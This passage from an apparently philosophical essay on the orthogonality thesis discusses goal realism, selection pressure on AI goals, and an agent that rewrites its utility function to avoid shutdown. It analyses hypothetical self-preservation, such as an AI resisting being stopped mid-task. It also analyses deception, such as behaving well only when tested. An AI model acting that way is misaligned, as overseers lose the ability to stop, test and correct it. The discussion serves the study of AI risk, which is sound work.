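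This shows that one design mixes beliefs and values, but other designs might keep them apart, as the agent with the roll of wire does. Taylor answers that simple ways of separating them tend to fail once a system has enough computing power. A search through a huge number of programs may find one that has its own aims and takes over the system. One critic was confident that designers could protect a system against this. Neither side can yet support its view with an example of a superintelligence.

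If Taylor is right, the weak thesis mostly survives. Intelligent agents could still end up with very different goals, and she doesn't claim that any of those goals would be good for people. But designers could not expect a superintelligence to keep the present-day human values they installed in it. She guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is about three degrees away from diagonal, although she says it is unclear what question this answers. Another researcher guessed 60 degrees. Nobody has explained how to measure the angle, so these numbers only indicate how strongly each researcher expects values to converge.

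The views also disagree about when an agent's goal has changed. Suppose the paperclip agent starts to include paperclips 20 nanometres long in its count. A goal realist would ask whether its evaluator changed. An interpretationist might say equally well that it has a new goal or that it understands the old one better. On the as-if view, the modeller can choose either description.

### Goals that survive competition

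Nick Land's followers go further than Taylor. They accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but think competition would eliminate it. Almost any agent needs resources, security and better ways of thinking, whatever its final goal. An agent that wants paperclips also has to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of its latest theory of the world. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't have this extra work, so over time such agents should win. Land's followers don't expect the winners to care about people.

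Some critics of the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, like some moral realists, point to what people have done with minds that evolved for survival and reproduction, such as building particle accelerators and devoting their lives to chess. These critics think intelligence changed the original drives, and they see no reason to expect a far more intelligent machine to keep a goal as crude as making paperclips.

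Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that it concerns which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, perhaps in a universe with no rivals, not competition. Nobody, they say, thinks that all goals are equally likely to survive a struggle for resources. This is a fair reply for both forms of the thesis as Yudkowsky defines them, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the thesis to predict what real AI systems will want.

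As a forecast, the selection argument depends on how large the disadvantage is and how long the competition lasts. Selection can only affect agents through what they do. An agent that wants intelligence as a means to paperclips will invest in it as much as one that wants intelligence for its own sake, until it starts making paperclips. Suppose translating its goal makes the paperclip agent grow 1% less than its rival in each round. After ten rounds it is about 10% smaller, but after 1,000 rounds its rival is about 23,000 times as large. If it defeats every rival in the tenth round, however, the later rounds never happen. Land's followers answer that even an agent with no rivals must keep thinking in order to repair itself and control its descendants. But a paperclip maximiser would do that too, because otherwise it would make fewer paperclips.

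Competition might not favour intelligence either. Thinking uses energy, so selection could remove any intelligence that uses more energy than it helps to gain. The winners might be fairly simple machines that spread through space and consume whatever they find. Others reply that intelligence also brings in resources, as it has for humans, and that a group with good strategists should beat one without. Ants and humans have both survived on Earth, which suggests that competition needn't produce a single winning level of intelligence, let alone a single goal.

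### An agent that changes its goal because others can see it

An agent may also give up its goal on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip maximiser whose programmers fear it and might turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want.

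Suppose that with its original goal, the agent has a 10% chance of staying switched on, in which case it would make a million paperclips. Its expected output is therefore 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 paperclips. If it changes its goal, the programmers will certainly leave it on, but it will make only 500,000 because only half its effort will go into paperclips. The change is well worth making by the standard of its original goal.

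Miller and colleagues argue that the agent would not do better by keeping its goal and behaving as if it had changed, because the programmers' decision depends on the goal itself, which they can at least partly observe, perhaps by reading the agent's code. The argument also assumes that the agent cares how others treat it. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goal.

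Miller and colleagues use the terms "strong" and "weak" orthogonality differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong form is that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their example counts against this, because a more intelligent agent would understand better how its goal affects other agents, and so would have different reasons to change it. Their weak form requires only that the goal and the level of intelligence are compatible in some environment. The example doesn't affect that claim, or Yudkowsky's claims about which agents are possible.

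A series of such changes can leave an agent working against its original goal. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A more powerful agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make together would compensate for having no paperclips, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it willingly agreed to each change. To prevent this, it should have included in its first change a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

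Miller and colleagues think that if many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources, and even a slight disadvantage is fatal, each might have to give up almost everything it originally wanted. Any agent could do a little better by caring more about being a reliable ally, and the others would have to match it. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goal, unless the agents agreed to limit the competition. This differs from the convergence that moral realists describe, because no agent learns that its original goal was mistaken.

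The example seems to favour goal realism, since the programmers inspect a goal that the agent really has. But they care about the goal only because they can use it to predict what the agent will do once they can no longer turn the agent off. A supporter of the as-if view could say that the agent changes its program so that it will behave differently, and lets the programmers check the change.

### Whether reliable prediction is enough

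People can worry about misdirected AI without believing that an AI's goals are objective facts about it. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to stop the explosion because people will die. The missile is dangerous whether or not it has a goal. Dung uses a deflationary notion of a goal, on which attributing a goal to a system describes a pattern in its behaviour. Dung suggests that this notion can cover both current AI and more powerful future systems. If the pattern is reliable and harmful, we have enough reason to act.

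But the prediction has to cover more than ordinary behaviour. Suppose a factory manager is deciding whether to let an AI system control more machines. The system has made good paperclips for a year and has always stopped when it completed an order. She needs to know what it would do if someone tried to stop it in the middle of an order. If it works by habit, disconnecting a machine will probably be enough to stop it. If it plans, it may find another machine or try to prevent her from disconnecting the first one. She could test this by disconnecting a machine, but a system that recognised the test might behave well only during the test, so she would have a practical reason to examine its internal workings.

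The manager also needs to know what the system would aim for if it became more intelligent. If it has a separate evaluator that stays fixed as its planning improves, tests on today's version will show what a better version would aim for. If Taylor is right that reasoning changes values as well as beliefs, those tests could be misleading even if they describe today's version perfectly. She has to answer this question about how the system works and would develop whether she is a goal realist, an interpretationist or a supporter of the as-if view.
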